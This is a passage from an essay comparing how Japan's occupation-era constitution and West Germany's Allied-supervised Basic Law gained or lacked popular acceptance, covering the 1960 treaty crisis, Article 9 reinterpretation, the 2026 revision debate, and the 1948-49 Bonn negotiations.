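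This account conflates a bargain with a veto. A party with more than a third of the seats can block amendments even if it hates the constitution and would overthrow it if it could. The claim that the constitution was self-enforcing therefore needs evidence of how people responded when someone seemed to threaten it. Elkins and colleagues look for that evidence in 1960.

### The security treaty crisis of 1960

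Kishi, prime minister since 1957, negotiated a revised security treaty with the United States that gave Japan a larger role in its own defence. Opposition members saw it as a threat to Article 9. On the night of 19 May 1960 Socialists tried to prevent a vote by blocking the speaker of the lower house. Police carried them out, and the house approved the treaty with the opposition absent. Under the constitution that approval would become final after thirty days even if the upper house did nothing. Protesters therefore had a deadline, and huge crowds surrounded the Diet for the next month. The treaty took effect anyway, but Kishi resigned and Ikeda replaced him.

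Elkins and colleagues see this as a case of citizens enforcing the constitution. In their account, Kishi threatened to break the constitutional order, and people who would normally have waited for someone else to act protested together and punished him. They point out that left-wing protest or a right-wing reaction might instead have brought the constitution down, or that Kishi might have made a habit of passing measures while his opponents were absent.

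It helped that people knew the constitution, which is unusual for a text that foreigners wrote in secret. It was written in colloquial Japanese, whereas the Meiji Constitution had used archaic legal language. *Constitution-Making In Occupied Japan* (Van Sant, 1999), a review of Shoichi Koseki's history of the drafting, mentions the official campaign that introduced the new constitution to the public. The authorities printed 20 million booklets, one for each household, and promoted the constitution with songs, films and essay contests. By 1960 a generation of students had gone through school under it.

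The crisis fits the theory less neatly than Elkins and colleagues suggest. The theory relies on a written rule that everyone can see a ruler break, but no article of the constitution forbids holding a vote without the opposition. Article 56 requires only a third of the members to be present, and the LDP had far more than that on its own. The protesters were defending a norm of fair parliamentary conduct, and many simply hated the treaty or distrusted Kishi, who had served in the wartime cabinet. They did not stop the treaty, and in November the voters gave the LDP another comfortable majority. But the protests made confrontation over Article 9 look dangerous to conservative politicians, and later prime ministers were slow to try it again.

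### A forecast that failed

In 2008, Elkins and colleagues wrote that the equilibrium had "fallen apart" and that a change to this central bargain seemed likely within a few years. The Socialists had all but collapsed after a brief and unsuccessful spell in government in the mid-1990s, and the revisionists had gained the upper hand in the LDP. The new main opposition, the Democratic Party, included former LDP hawks. When the LDP proposed reform, the other parties rushed to write their own proposals instead of resisting.

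Eighteen years later there has been no amendment, and unlucky timing does not fully explain why. From 2016 to 2019, parties open to revision held about two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Shinzo Abe, prime minister throughout, had made revision a priority and in 2017 called for an amendment by 2020, but the Diet never voted on one.

A blocking minority of Socialists can explain why the constitution went unamended during the Cold War, but not since. The theory of self-enforcement can still hold if voters now do the blocking, since any amendment also needs their approval. The forecast also failed to separate amending a constitution from overturning it. An amendment made under the agreed rules does not overturn a constitution, and West Germany amended its Basic Law often and kept it. Elkins and colleagues themselves expected most of the Japanese document, including its rights, to survive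 the change. A constitution can be secure and still change every few years, so the lack of any amendment in Japan needs a separate explanation.

### The amendment rule

One explanation for the constitution's survival is that Article 96 makes amendment too hard. Two-thirds of each house must vote for a proposal, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. Country Studies, an American reference series, gives the extreme difficulty of amendment as one reason the conservative campaigns after 1952 failed. The LDP has also complained that amendment is too hard.

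Comparison with other countries shows that the required two-thirds vote in the legislature is not enough to explain why Japan's constitution has never been amended. *The Anomalous Life of the Japanese Constitution* (McElwain 2017) finds, from a database of the world's constitutions, that 76 per cent of those in force have the same requirement. Constitutions with that requirement are still amended about once every nine years on average. If each had a one-in-nine chance of amendment every year, regardless of circumstances, the chance that a given one would go 79 years without amendment would be (8/9)^79, or roughly 1 in 11,000. This calculation is a simplification, because some countries are much more reluctant to amend their constitutions than others.

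The referendum requirement is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because McElwain found no consistent international data on such requirements. Law thinks it has frustrated the LDP for decades, even though Japan has never held a constitutional referendum and the Diet passed no law on how to run one until 2007. A governing party that proposes an amendment and loses the vote will have damaged its cause for a generation, so it has good reason to wait until it is confident of winning. On this view, Article 96 matters mainly because it gives weight to public opinion. Law would consider amendment too difficult if the people could not change the constitution when they wanted to, and he sees no sign that this has happened in Japan.

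### A short text

McElwain argues that Japan seldom needs to amend its constitution because it contains so little. The English translation has just under 5,000 words, compared with an average of 21,000 for constitutions today. Among democracies, only Iceland's is shorter. Japan's constitution lists 17 of the 26 common rights that McElwain and a colleague looked for, more than all but four other constitutions of its time, but it leaves many political institutions to ordinary law.

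In a study with Jean Clipperton, McElwain found that 74 per cent of countries' first constitutional amendments concern political institutions, such as terms of office or election procedures. In Japan, the Diet can change most such rules by a simple majority. Article 47 leaves the electoral system to statute, and the Diet has revised the election law 54 times since 1950, including a 1994 revision that completely replaced the lower house's system. It could also abolish the country's 47 prefectures by passing a law, because the constitution does not name them.

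The constitution's brevity explains well why it lacks amendments that nobody has wanted, but it does little to explain why Article 9 remains unamended. Article 9 is famous, and most of the argument is about it. It is also one of the constitution's few detailed provisions, and it bars Japan from ever maintaining an army, so the brevity of the rest of the text does not help a government that wants one.

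### Changing the constitution without amending it

Japanese governments dealt with that provision by reinterpreting it. In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, Law distinguishes the "large-C" constitution, which is the document, from the "small-c" constitution, which consists of the rules, practices and understandings that govern the state. Japan's small-c constitution has changed even though the document has not. Officials give some clauses new meanings and leave others unenforced. Still others become what Law calls "zombie" provisions, which everyone formally respects although they no longer have any effect.

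Article 89 appears to go unenforced. It forbids spending public money on educational enterprises outside public control, yet the state has long subsidised private schools and universities.

The armed forces are the most important example of reinterpretation. After the Korean War began in 1950, MacArthur authorised a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The government holds that Article 9 bans "war potential" but permits the minimum force Japan needs to defend itself. McElwain notes that by 2017 these forces had the eighth-largest military budget in the world.

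For decades the government also held that Article 9 barred Japan from fighting to defend an ally when Japan was not under attack. In July 2014 Abe's cabinet changed this interpretation to let Japan use force if an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's survival. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, one of them invited by the LDP, told a Diet commission that the bills to implement the change were unconstitutional. The Diet passed them that September amid large protests.

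Informal change largely explains why the constitution has not been formally amended. Each reinterpretation gave conservatives part of what they wanted from an amendment and less reason to risk a referendum. Informal change also complicates the use of Japan as a precedent. Popular sovereignty, parliamentary government and the symbolic emperor have lasted roughly as the occupiers designed them, but Japan has built a powerful military while MacArthur's ban on armed forces remains in the text. Japanese people have made that part of the constitution their own, though largely through cabinet lawyers and without a vote on the text.

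### The American guarantee

A country can renounce war more easily if another country will defend it. Koseki's *Forgotten Sequel* describes how the Cold War drew Japan into a security relationship with the United States between the outbreak of the Korean War and the signing of the first security treaty in 1951. Under American protection, Japan could keep Article 9, spend little on arms and concentrate on growth. If it had faced the Soviet Union and China alone, Article 9 would probably not have survived the 1950s.

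The guarantee did not mean that the United States kept enforcing the constitution. The 1951 treaty let American forces help suppress large internal disturbances stirred up from outside, if the Japanese government asked, but the revised treaty of 1960 dropped this provision. The Americans had also changed their minds about Article 9 almost at once. They wanted Japan to rearm, and in 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that disarming it had been a mistake. Yoshida used the clause to justify rearming slowly. Because Japan kept Article 9 after the United States wanted to be rid of it, the article was no longer imposed in any ordinary sense.

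American protection made it feasible for Japan to keep Article 9, but it does not explain why voters wanted to keep it. It also does not explain why the rest of the constitution went unamended, since the emperor's status and citizens' rights have nothing to do with who defends Japan.

### What the Japanese have wanted

Opinion began to settle before the constitution became law. In the poll of February 1946, just over half had wanted an elected committee to prepare the revision. After the government published its draft, 67 per cent accepted its procedure and 32 per cent wanted a popular convention, according to a *Mainichi* poll from 27 May that Kawagishi cites. He thinks demand for a convention faded because the draft was more progressive than people had expected. That is plausible, although the two polls may have reached different kinds of people, and the censors were still hiding who had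 written the draft.

The results of later polls depend heavily on the question. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a conservative newspaper that supports revision, has asked people for decades whether it would be better to amend the present constitution or not. In 2004, 65 per cent favoured amendment. By 2008, the year Elkins and colleagues published their forecast, support had dropped to about 43 per cent and opponents were very slightly ahead. Someone who favours amendment may want a right to privacy, a stronger army or a weaker upper house. Support for revising Article 9 itself is lower. Law, writing around 2016, reported that only a quarter to a third of the public favoured it. He also wrote that there had been no reliable sign of majority support for any amendment. That is too strong given the *Yomiuri*'s results, but those majorities never agreed on a particular change.

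*Constitutional Stability in Japan Not Due to Popular Approval* disputes the idea that the constitution's survival amounts to acceptance. It cites the American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, who argues that a constitution takes root only when people feel committed to a history in which they gave it to themselves. Rubenfeld says doubts about a constitution's legitimacy will persist where the people did not enact it democratically, and he uses Japan as a typical example.

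People may leave a constitution unamended because they rarely think about it, not because they endorse it. Japanese politicians still argue about who wrote theirs, eighty years on. But indifference would not explain why support for amendment falls when people are asked about Article 9, or why proposals to change that article keep drawing street protests. Many Japanese seem attached to what the constitution has come to stand for, whatever they think of its origin.

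### The revision drive of 2026

Japanese politics has recently shifted in favour of the revisionists. In October 2025 the LDP under Sanae Takaichi, a long-standing advocate of revision, formed a coalition with the Japan Innovation Party and agreed to draft an amendment to Article 9. In the February 2026 election the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house seats on its own. In April Takaichi told her party's convention that she wanted a proposal "in sight" by the next convention, since scheduled for February 2027. In June Ryall (2026), in *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises*, described a right-wing supermajority as clearing the way for amendment.

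Amendment is still uncertain, however, because the coalition has no majority in the upper house, let alone two-thirds, and the next election there is not due until 2028. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the parties have made the most progress on an emergency clause, which could extend legislators' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law after a disaster or an armed attack. They have a draft outline, but opposition parties are resisting and the LDP has not pushed ahead with a drafting committee.

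The two governing parties do not agree on Article 9 either. The LDP would keep the present wording and add a new article mentioning the Self-Defense Forces, much as Abe proposed in 2017. The Innovation Party would delete the paragraph that bans war potential and write a national defence force into the constitution. When Abe made his proposal, McElwain argued that insisting on such an amendment suggested the LDP doubted its own argument, since the party has always maintained that the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional.

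Public interest is limited. *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (Jiji Press, 2026) found little active national debate. About 14,000 people rallied outside the Diet to defend the constitution on 3 November, the eightieth anniversary of its promulgation, according to *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (Xinhua, 2026). Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency and opposes Japanese rearmament, so it may have reason to overstate the turnout, but even its figure is modest and far below the crowds of 1960.

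Voters do not fit neatly into either camp. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, finds that they broadly support the defence buildup in response to growing threats from abroad but disagree with the LDP about the need to amend Article 9. Takaichi's cabinet has been fairly popular since it took office, but that support does not extend to her effort to amend the constitution. This is roughly what one would expect after seventy years of reinterpretation. If Japan can already buy the destroyers and missiles it wants, amending the article looks unnecessary, and some voters may value the current text as a limit on how those weapons are used.

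### What a first amendment would mean

Takaichi presents revision as something the Japanese people should at last do for themselves, and many of her supporters see it as the end of an American imposition. But an amendment could just as well be a sign that the Japanese have taken ownership of the constitution. They would be using Article 96, which came with the occupation's text, and accepting that a change is valid only if it follows that procedure, whereas people who reject a constitution do not usually take such care to obey its rules.

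The content of an amendment would matter too. An emergency clause, or a sentence acknowledging the Self-Defense Forces, which have existed since 1954, would leave the occupation's main principles in place. Sakaiya's subtitle, *Amending Article 9 to Defend Constitutionalism*, suggests amending because a constitution loses authority when its text and the state's conduct drift too far apart, a reason unrelated to resentment of the Americans. Deleting the ban on war potential would be a clearer break with MacArthur. Restoring the emperor's sovereignty would reject the 1946 settlement altogether, but nobody in the governing coalition is proposing it.

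Tsuneo Kitamura, an LDP member of the upper house, told its constitutional commission in November that it was "extremely abnormal" that the people had never been asked about revision. His party did much to cause this, but he is right that Japanese voters have never voted on any part of the constitution. A referendum would still limit them to the existing text or the Diet's proposal, much as MacArthur's control of the agenda limited the choice in 1946, but this time voters could say no. If they refused to change Article 9, they would be freely keeping a clause MacArthur had insisted on, which would be better evidence of acceptance than another eighty years without a vote.

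## West Germany, 1948 to 1949: a constitution written on Allied terms

The Allies told politicians in western Germany to write a constitution, set out roughly what kind it had to be, and kept the right to reject it, but they never supplied a finished draft. The Germans bargained over the terms, and had more room to do so than the Japanese cabinet had in 1946.

By 1948 the four powers occupying Germany no longer governed it together, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States, Britain and France met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg and decided to turn the three western zones into a state.

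### The Frankfurt Documents and the premiers' reply

On 1 July 1948 the three military governors, Lucius Clay for the United States, Sir Brian Robertson for Britain and Pierre Koenig for France, met the premiers of the western German states in Frankfurt and gave them three papers, now known as the Frankfurt Documents. The first, reproduced in GHDI's online collection of German historical documents as *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), authorised the premiers to call a constituent assembly by 1 September. The constitution had to be democratic and "of federal type", protect the rights of the states, provide adequate central authority and guarantee individual freedoms. If the governors found that it met these principles, each state would hold a referendum, and approval in two-thirds of the states would make it binding on all of them. The second paper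 dealt with state boundaries. The third listed powers that the Allies meant to keep afterwards under a separate occupation statute.

The premiers wanted self-government, but founding a western state might make the division of Germany permanent. At a conference in Koblenz from 8 to 10 July, they accepted the task but described it differently. According to GHDI's *The "Koblenz Decisions" of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948), a German constitution would have to wait until a solution for all of Germany was possible and German sovereignty had been sufficiently restored. In the meantime, the state parliaments would elect a "Parliamentary Council" instead of a constituent assembly to draft a "basic law" for the western zones. Instead of holding the referendum, the premiers would consult the state parliaments and then ask the governors for permission to promulgate the law.

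The occupiers had asked for a popular vote, but the elected German premiers did not want one. They thought it would give the document the standing of a real constitution, and that an occupied part of a divided country was in no position to make one. The Americans and British at first objected to the premiers' proposed changes. Over the following weeks, the governors accepted the premiers' names for the document and the council but left the method of ratification open.

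### The Herrenchiemsee draft and the Parliamentary Council

The premiers next appointed a committee of experts, which met from 10 to 23 August on Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake. It produced a complete draft of 149 articles, with alternative versions where the members disagreed. The committee took two weeks, hardly longer than SCAP's staff had spent on their draft in Tokyo, but its members were Germans who remembered the collapse of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. The politicians who took over the draft argued about it for another eight months.

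The Parliamentary Council opened in Bonn on 1 September. The state parliaments had elected its 65 voting members, of whom only four were women, as *75 Years German Basic Law* notes. The Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), together had 27 seats, as did the Social Democrats (SPD). The liberal Free Democrats (FDP) had five, and three small parties, including the Communists, had two each. Konrad Adenauer of the CDU became president of the Council, and Carlo Schmid of the SPD chaired its main committee. Delegates from Berlin could speak in committee but not vote.

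Either large party could have tried to outvote the other with the FDP's help, and both were tempted at times, but they mostly held back. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke 1995) quotes a British Foreign Office assessment from November 1948 that no Basic Law could last long if a major party opposed its main provisions, and that the leaders on both sides had accepted this. They were trying to write a Basic Law that neither party would later want to overturn, which is the condition for a self-enforcing constitution.

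### The requirements the Allies held back

The Council's members believed they were bound only by the broad terms of the Frankfurt Documents, but the governors had a more detailed list that the Germans had not seen. The three governments had agreed on it in May 1948, in the London Conference's *Letter of Advice to Military Governors Regarding German Constitution*. It called for a second chamber representing the states, limits on emergency powers, an independent judiciary able to review federal laws, and a federal government confined to powers that the constitution listed. Education, culture and religious affairs were to stay with the states. Under the strictest provision, the federal government could raise and spend money only for its own tasks.

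Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, later explained in the British Cabinet's *Germany-Basic Law (Provisional Constitution)* (1949) that the occupying powers had kept their requirements secret because they did not want to give the impression at the outset that they were imposing a form of constitution. The secrecy worked badly, because the Council drifted away from requirements it did not know about. Each governor kept liaison officers near Bonn who followed the debates and passed on hints, often at dinners and cocktail parties. In November, Adenauer complained that Council members kept misunderstanding what they heard there, and he asked the Allies to put their views in writing.

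On 22 November 1948 the Allies gave the Parliamentary Council a memorandum that repeated most of the Letter of Advice, without revealing where the wording came from, and added two demands about the civil service. The main committee resolved, with only the Communist opposed, that its members would go on working as representatives of the German people. Schmid said the Allies could accept or reject a finished text but should not interfere while the Council was writing it. Robert Murphy, Clay's political adviser, reported to Washington that some delegates feared the memorandum would discredit federalism by making it look like a product of foreign pressure (Murphy 1948, *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary*). Many of these delegates were already federalists and did not want to look as if they were taking orders from the Allies.

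Allied pressure also became part of the conflict between the German parties. When Adenauer met the military governors in Frankfurt in mid-December, he told them about the parties' disputes, and the SPD accused him of inviting the Allies to overrule decisions that his side had lost in committee. The SPD's head office considered a motion to remove him as president but soon dropped the idea. The British liaison officer, Rolland Chaput de Saintonge, shared some of the SPD's suspicion. He thought Adenauer hoped the governors would rescue the CDU from the difficulties caused by its lack of a clear policy.

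### The quarrel over federal finance

By the new year the large parties were close to agreement on most subjects except taxation. The Allies wanted the states to collect and spend their own taxes. They believed that state governments that relied on the centre for their income would eventually have to do as it wished, whatever powers the constitution gave them. The federal government could set rates and general rules for state taxes only where uniformity was essential.

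The SPD, the FDP and much of the CDU thought this would leave the country ungovernable. War damage and the arrival of millions of refugees had hit some states much harder than others. Schleswig-Holstein, which was poor and crowded with refugees, could not have matched richer states' spending on schools and welfare from its own taxes. The Council therefore wanted a federal tax administration and an equalisation system to move revenue from richer states to poorer ones. It proposed to protect the states through the Bundesrat, a second chamber of state government members that could block tax laws affecting the states. The French and Americans answered that these members would follow their parties. Robertson disagreed, because each state had to cast its votes as a bloc, as its government instructed.

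A committee from the main parties worked out a compromise that kept most of this system, and the Council sent its draft to the governors on 10 February 1949, who discussed it six days later. Murphy (1949) reported in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary* that Clay was greatly disappointed and remarked that "we can probably only get what we want by dictating it". Clay was prepared to refuse the draft even if that meant there would be no West German government. Robertson warned that the SPD cared most about the finance clauses, and that changing them could destroy the agreement between the parties and lead SPD-governed states to reject the whole constitution.

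On 2 March the Military Governors told the Council's representatives which deviations they would overlook and which they would not. They supplied new wording for several articles. One provided that any part of a shared tax the federal government did not need would stay with the states "as and where collected", which ruled out equalisation. The Governors called these changes suggestions, but the French authorities indicated that they were final. The British insisted to their allies that they had never agreed to an ultimatum.

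The Council appointed a committee of seven to reply, but the committee conceded very little on finance. Clay complained that its proposals would create a state more centralised than Hitler's. At a meeting with the Germans on 25 March, the French liaison officer declared the discussion over before it had properly begun, which showed the Germans how badly the Allies were divided.

The three foreign ministers broke the deadlock in Washington, where they had gathered to sign the North Atlantic Treaty. On 5 April they sent the Council a message that seemed to support the governors. On 8 April they agreed on a second message, which promised "sympathetic consideration" to any finance clauses that gave both levels of government enough money and independence. But they let the governors decide when to deliver it, and Clay held it back because he expected the SPD to treat it as a victory.

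Robertson was less patient, and on 14 April he gave Schmid and another SPD negotiator, Walter Menzel, strong hints about the second message. He urged them to develop its contents as "their own proposals and not as coming from me". Six days later the SPD's leader, Kurt Schumacher, had his party reject the Allied demands at a conference in Hanover. Schumacher knew the occupiers were ready to give way, but the rejection looked like defiance. The governors released the message on 22 April, under pressure from London and Washington. Adenauer, who had been willing to meet more of the Allied demands, felt that they had made a fool of him.

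Germans and Allies settled the matter in Frankfurt on 25 April. The Basic Law would permit both equalisation between the states and federal grants to poorer ones. The grants resembled the American system Clay knew, so he could claim some success. Robertson noted with amusement that translation difficulties kept the Germans from realising for a while that they were getting what they wanted. All the parties except the Communists had already agreed to affirm that one another's decisions rested "solely on German considerations, free of foreign influences". This pledge was much closer to the truth than the Japanese cabinet's claim to have written the SCAP draft, but it served a similar purpose, since no party wanted its rivals to call it a tool of the occupiers.

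Birke's account relies on British files and presents the British rather favourably. Chaput de Saintonge's claim that Clay's stubbornness led directly to a more centralised constitution deserves particular caution, since he had opposed Clay throughout. But Murphy's report from the American side confirms the main division between the two generals, and the final text shows that Clay got much less than he asked for in March.

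### Approval without a popular vote

The Parliamentary Council passed the Basic Law on 8 May 1949, four years to the day after Germany's surrender, by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU members voted against it, as did the Communists and the two other small parties.

The governors approved the text on 12 May. In GHDI's *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949), they praised it but set conditions. The federal government could not take command of state police forces in an emergency until the occupation authorities agreed. Berlin could send representatives to the new parliament, but they could not vote and the federation could not govern the city. Apart from some redrawing in the south-west, state boundaries had to stay as they were until a peace treaty. The governors also quoted an English wording for the clause on when the federal government could legislate in fields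 it shared with the states, and said the Allies would interpret the German text accordingly.

By this time a referendum was no longer an option. When Adenauer had asked about ratification on 2 March, the governors still preferred a popular vote, but Robertson privately told London that a referendum would be a "disastrous course". Communists and the far right opposed the Basic Law, as did Catholic bishops unhappy about its provisions on schools. Robertson feared that only about 60 per cent of those entitled to vote might support it, "not nearly enough to make a convincing show", and that Soviet propaganda would exploit the result. The premiers' objection on principle and Robertson's fear of the result both led to ratification by state parliaments. The Basic Law required approval by two-thirds of them, and West Germans never voted on it directly.

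Ten of the eleven state parliaments approved the Basic Law. The Bavarian parliament, which thought the text gave too much power to the centre, rejected it by 101 votes to 63. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* notes that it also passed a resolution recognising that the Basic Law would be valid in Bavaria. Its refusal was sincere but carried little risk, since everyone expected the other states to provide the necessary majority. Still, an elected body had voted against the constitution and the occupiers did not punish it, which had no parallel in Japan. The Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) records ratification in the week of 16 to 22 May, and the Council promulgated the text on 23 May.

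### Allied demands and the lessons of Weimar

Some of the Basic Law's best-known clauses did not come from any Allied list. Under the Weimar constitution, a majority in parliament could bring down a chancellor without agreeing on a successor. In 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, so they could block any government, though they would never have governed together. Article 67 of the Basic Law prevents this by letting the Bundestag, the elected lower house, dismiss a chancellor only if a majority of its members elects a new one. Germans call this the constructive vote of no confidence.

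Article 79(3) is a response to the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. The Reichstag passed the act after the arrest and intimidation of many deputies, but with the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment, so the Nazis could say they had followed the rules. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment, whatever its majority, that would affect the principle of human dignity, the basic principles of the democratic state, the division of the country into states or their part in making federal law. The Herrenchiemsee experts had already proposed a ban on amendments that would abolish the free and democratic order. In Tokyo, MacArthur had removed a clause that would have protected the new freedoms from later majorities, but the Germans in Bonn, who trusted their own future majorities less than he trusted Japan's, adopted a stronger one.

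| Provision | What the Allies asked for | What the Germans did |
|---|---|---|
| Division into states | A federal system | Agreed, though they disagreed about how strong the centre should be |
| Second chamber | A house representing the states | Chose delegates of state governments, an older German model |
| Emergency powers | Prompt review by parliament or courts | Took away the president's power to rule by decree, which had undermined Weimar |
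| Constitutional court | Independent judges able to review federal laws | Included one, as the Herrenchiemsee draft already had |
| Federal finance | Strict separation of federal and state money | Resisted, and kept equalisation |
| Civil servants in parliament | Resignation before taking a seat | Left any restriction to ordinary law |
| Dismissing a chancellor | Nothing | Required the election of a successor |
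| Unamendable principles | Nothing | Added Article 79(3) |
| Equality of the sexes | Nothing specific | Guaranteed it, after a campaign led by Elisabeth Selbert of the SPD |

The Allies and the Germans agreed on so much that several clauses cannot be credited to one side alone. The constitutional court is the clearest example. The Allies required judicial review in a letter the Herrenchiemsee experts had not seen, and the experts proposed a court for their own reasons. Beate Sirota drafted Japan's clause on equality of the sexes for the occupiers, whereas the German clause used Selbert's wording, which other Germans in Bonn first rejected and then accepted in January 1949 after public protests.

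The Allies also accepted features they disliked. A British commentary that Bevin circulated with the Military Governors' amendments found "a curious distrust of the people" in the draft. The draft had no popular initiatives or referendums on ordinary laws, which the Weimar constitution had allowed. Voters would not elect the president directly, and parties that threatened the democratic order could be banned. The writer worried that power might pass to a small group of senior officials, much as it had under Bismarck. He still concluded that the draft was democratic, and that the Germans, who would be working the system, understood their own traditions best.

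### The Occupation Statute

While the Germans were finishing the Basic Law, the Allied foreign ministers met in Washington and, on 8 April 1949, approved an Occupation Statute that would take precedence over it. The statute took effect in September, when the first federal government took office. Its text, in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman* (1949), gave the new state full legislative, executive and judicial powers except in reserved fields. These included disarmament, foreign affairs, foreign trade, reparations and the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The Allies also reserved the power to ensure that the Germans respected their own Basic Law.

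Ordinary laws took effect after 21 days unless the Allies objected, but amendments to the Basic Law needed their express approval. The Allies could take back full authority whenever they thought this "essential to security or to preserve democratic government in Germany". At Koblenz the premiers had asked for arbitration of disputes over the statute, and for doubtful cases to fall to German authorities. The Allies granted neither request, which left them to judge the extent of their own powers.

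West Germany therefore began with a constitution it had largely written but could not amend without Allied permission. The Allies loosened the Occupation Statute in 1951, when they let the government set up a foreign ministry, and ended it on 5 May 1955. They kept some emergency powers until West Germany passed its own emergency laws in 1968, and kept their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole until reunification.

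### Article 146

The premiers had insisted that the Basic Law was not yet Germany's constitution, and the Council wrote that view into the last article, Article 146. The Basic Law would cease to apply when "a constitution adopted by a free decision of the German people" came into force. In the preamble, the Council likewise described an order for a transitional period, adopted partly on behalf of Germans who had been unable to take part, chiefly those in the Soviet zone.

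In Article 146, "free" could mean free from division or free from foreign occupation. The premiers had cited both obstacles at Koblenz, and the article did not specify which one it meant. It also did not specify who would write the new constitution or how large a majority it would need. Article 23 let further parts of Germany join the existing order, so unification did not require a new constitution, and Germany unified in 1990 without one.

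Article 146 is unusual in a constitution because it comes close to an admission that the document lacks the origin a constitution is supposed to have. It let West Germans live under the Basic Law without pretending they had freely chosen it. Article 146 is also more compatible with Article 79(3) than it first appears, since Article 79(3) bars parliament from amending away the core principles, while Article 146 allows the people as a whole to adopt a new constitution. Lawyers still argue over whether a new constitution would have to keep those principles.

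### How far the Basic Law was imposed

Birke concludes that the Basic Law was "not imposed by diktat" but was seen as the Germans' independent work. The second half of that conclusion describes a perception, which the Allies and the parties had both worked to manage. *Constitutionalism as Postwar International Law* (Saunders 2020) more accurately describes the drafting as "internationally-supervised". The Allies decided that there would be a West German constitution, that it would be federal and when work on it would begin. They could have stopped the work at any point.

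The western powers had trouble using that veto. According to a British report from December 1948, most members of the Council believed that these powers needed a West German state so badly that they would accept any Basic Law. This belief was only somewhat exaggerated. Clay was ready to go without a West German government, but Robertson warned him and Koenig that rejecting the draft could interrupt their whole joint programme for western Germany. The Japanese cabinet had no such leverage in February 1946, because MacArthur could have taken his draft to the public without it.

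The dispute over finance is the best evidence that the Germans had real influence, because the Allies had made a specific demand and the Council rejected most of it. It does not show that the Germans were free to choose any constitution. No majority in Bonn wanted a dictatorship or a unitary state run by one party, so the Council never tested how much the Allies would accept on the questions that mattered most to them. The Allies would have opposed a vote to abolish the states much more firmly than a proposal to move tax revenue between them.

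Where the Allies did insist, on police powers, Berlin and state boundaries, they mostly got their way through reservations and the Occupation Statute instead of rewriting the Basic Law. This made their control easier to remove. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955 through treaties that ended the statute, without replacing its constitution. In Japan, the victors put their main security demand in the constitution, as Article 9, so deleting it would take a constitutional amendment.

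## Germany since 1949: how the Basic Law gained support

When the Basic Law took effect in May 1949, most West Germans had no opinion of it. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt 1970) summarises reports on the polls that the American military government had conducted in its zone since 1945. In surveys between May and September 1949, 39 per cent of people in the zone knew that the Parliamentary Council had drawn up a constitution, and only 17 per cent claimed to know anything about its contents. In late June the pollsters asked some 1,400 people in the zone, Bremen and West Berlin whether they would ratify it if they had the chance. Outside Berlin, most could not say. Among the few who knew about the constitution, 70 per cent would have voted yes.

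In March, the West German polling institute Allensbach asked people how interested they were in the coming constitution. About 21 per cent were very interested, 33 per cent were moderately interested, and 40 per cent did not care. General Robertson had feared that a referendum would produce an unconvincing result. These answers suggest he was right, though apathy was a bigger danger than opposition.

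### From indifference to pride

At the end of 1951 Allensbach asked a representative sample when in the twentieth century Germany had fared best. According to Schildt, in *Anmerkungen zum Wertehorizont der Bundesrepublik in den 1950er Jahren*, 44 per cent chose the Third Reich, 43 per cent the empire before 1914, 7 per cent the Weimar Republic and 2 per cent the time since 1945. Asked for the worst period, 80 per cent chose 1945 to 1949, the occupation years in which the Basic Law was written. That was ten times as many as chose the Second World War. Those who praised the Third Reich mostly had its peacetime years in mind, which, as History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times* explains, people associated with jobs, calm and order. The question measured living standards at least as much as political loyalty.

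Opinion then changed quickly. When pollsters repeated the question in 1959, about 42 per cent chose the Federal Republic, and by 1970 about 80 per cent did.

Pride in the political system took much longer. In 1959 the American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries for *The Civic Culture* (1963), using an open question about what made them proud of their country. Only 7 per cent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of the British. The political scientist David Conradt reported that the West German figure had risen to 31 per cent by 1978. Open questions produce low figures because people have to think of the answer themselves. A survey published by TU Dresden (2009) that asked specifically about the Basic Law found that 74 per cent were proud of it.

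West Germans went along with the new state more than twenty years before they took pride in it, and any explanation of the Basic Law's success has to account for that delay. Merritt (1980), in *Political perspectives in Germany*, reviewed the American surveys from 1949 to 1955 and found widespread acceptance of the new institutions and leaders.

### Prosperity and independence

Economic growth explains the early change well. During the occupation, large majorities told American pollsters that they preferred a government that guaranteed jobs to one that promoted liberty, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*. Unemployment reached 12 per cent in March 1950, when average wages were about the same as just before the First World War. By 1955 West Germany had full employment, and fewer people looked back fondly on the 1930s.

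Growth also paid for bargains with groups that had little reason to support the new state. A 1951 law restored job or pension rights to most of the officials who had lost their posts in 1945, including many former Nazis. A 1952 law compensated refugees and others for lost property. Both laws gave people who might otherwise have worked against the state a material reason to accept it. The first was an ugly way to buy stability, especially since the federal law to compensate the Nazis' victims came more than two years later.

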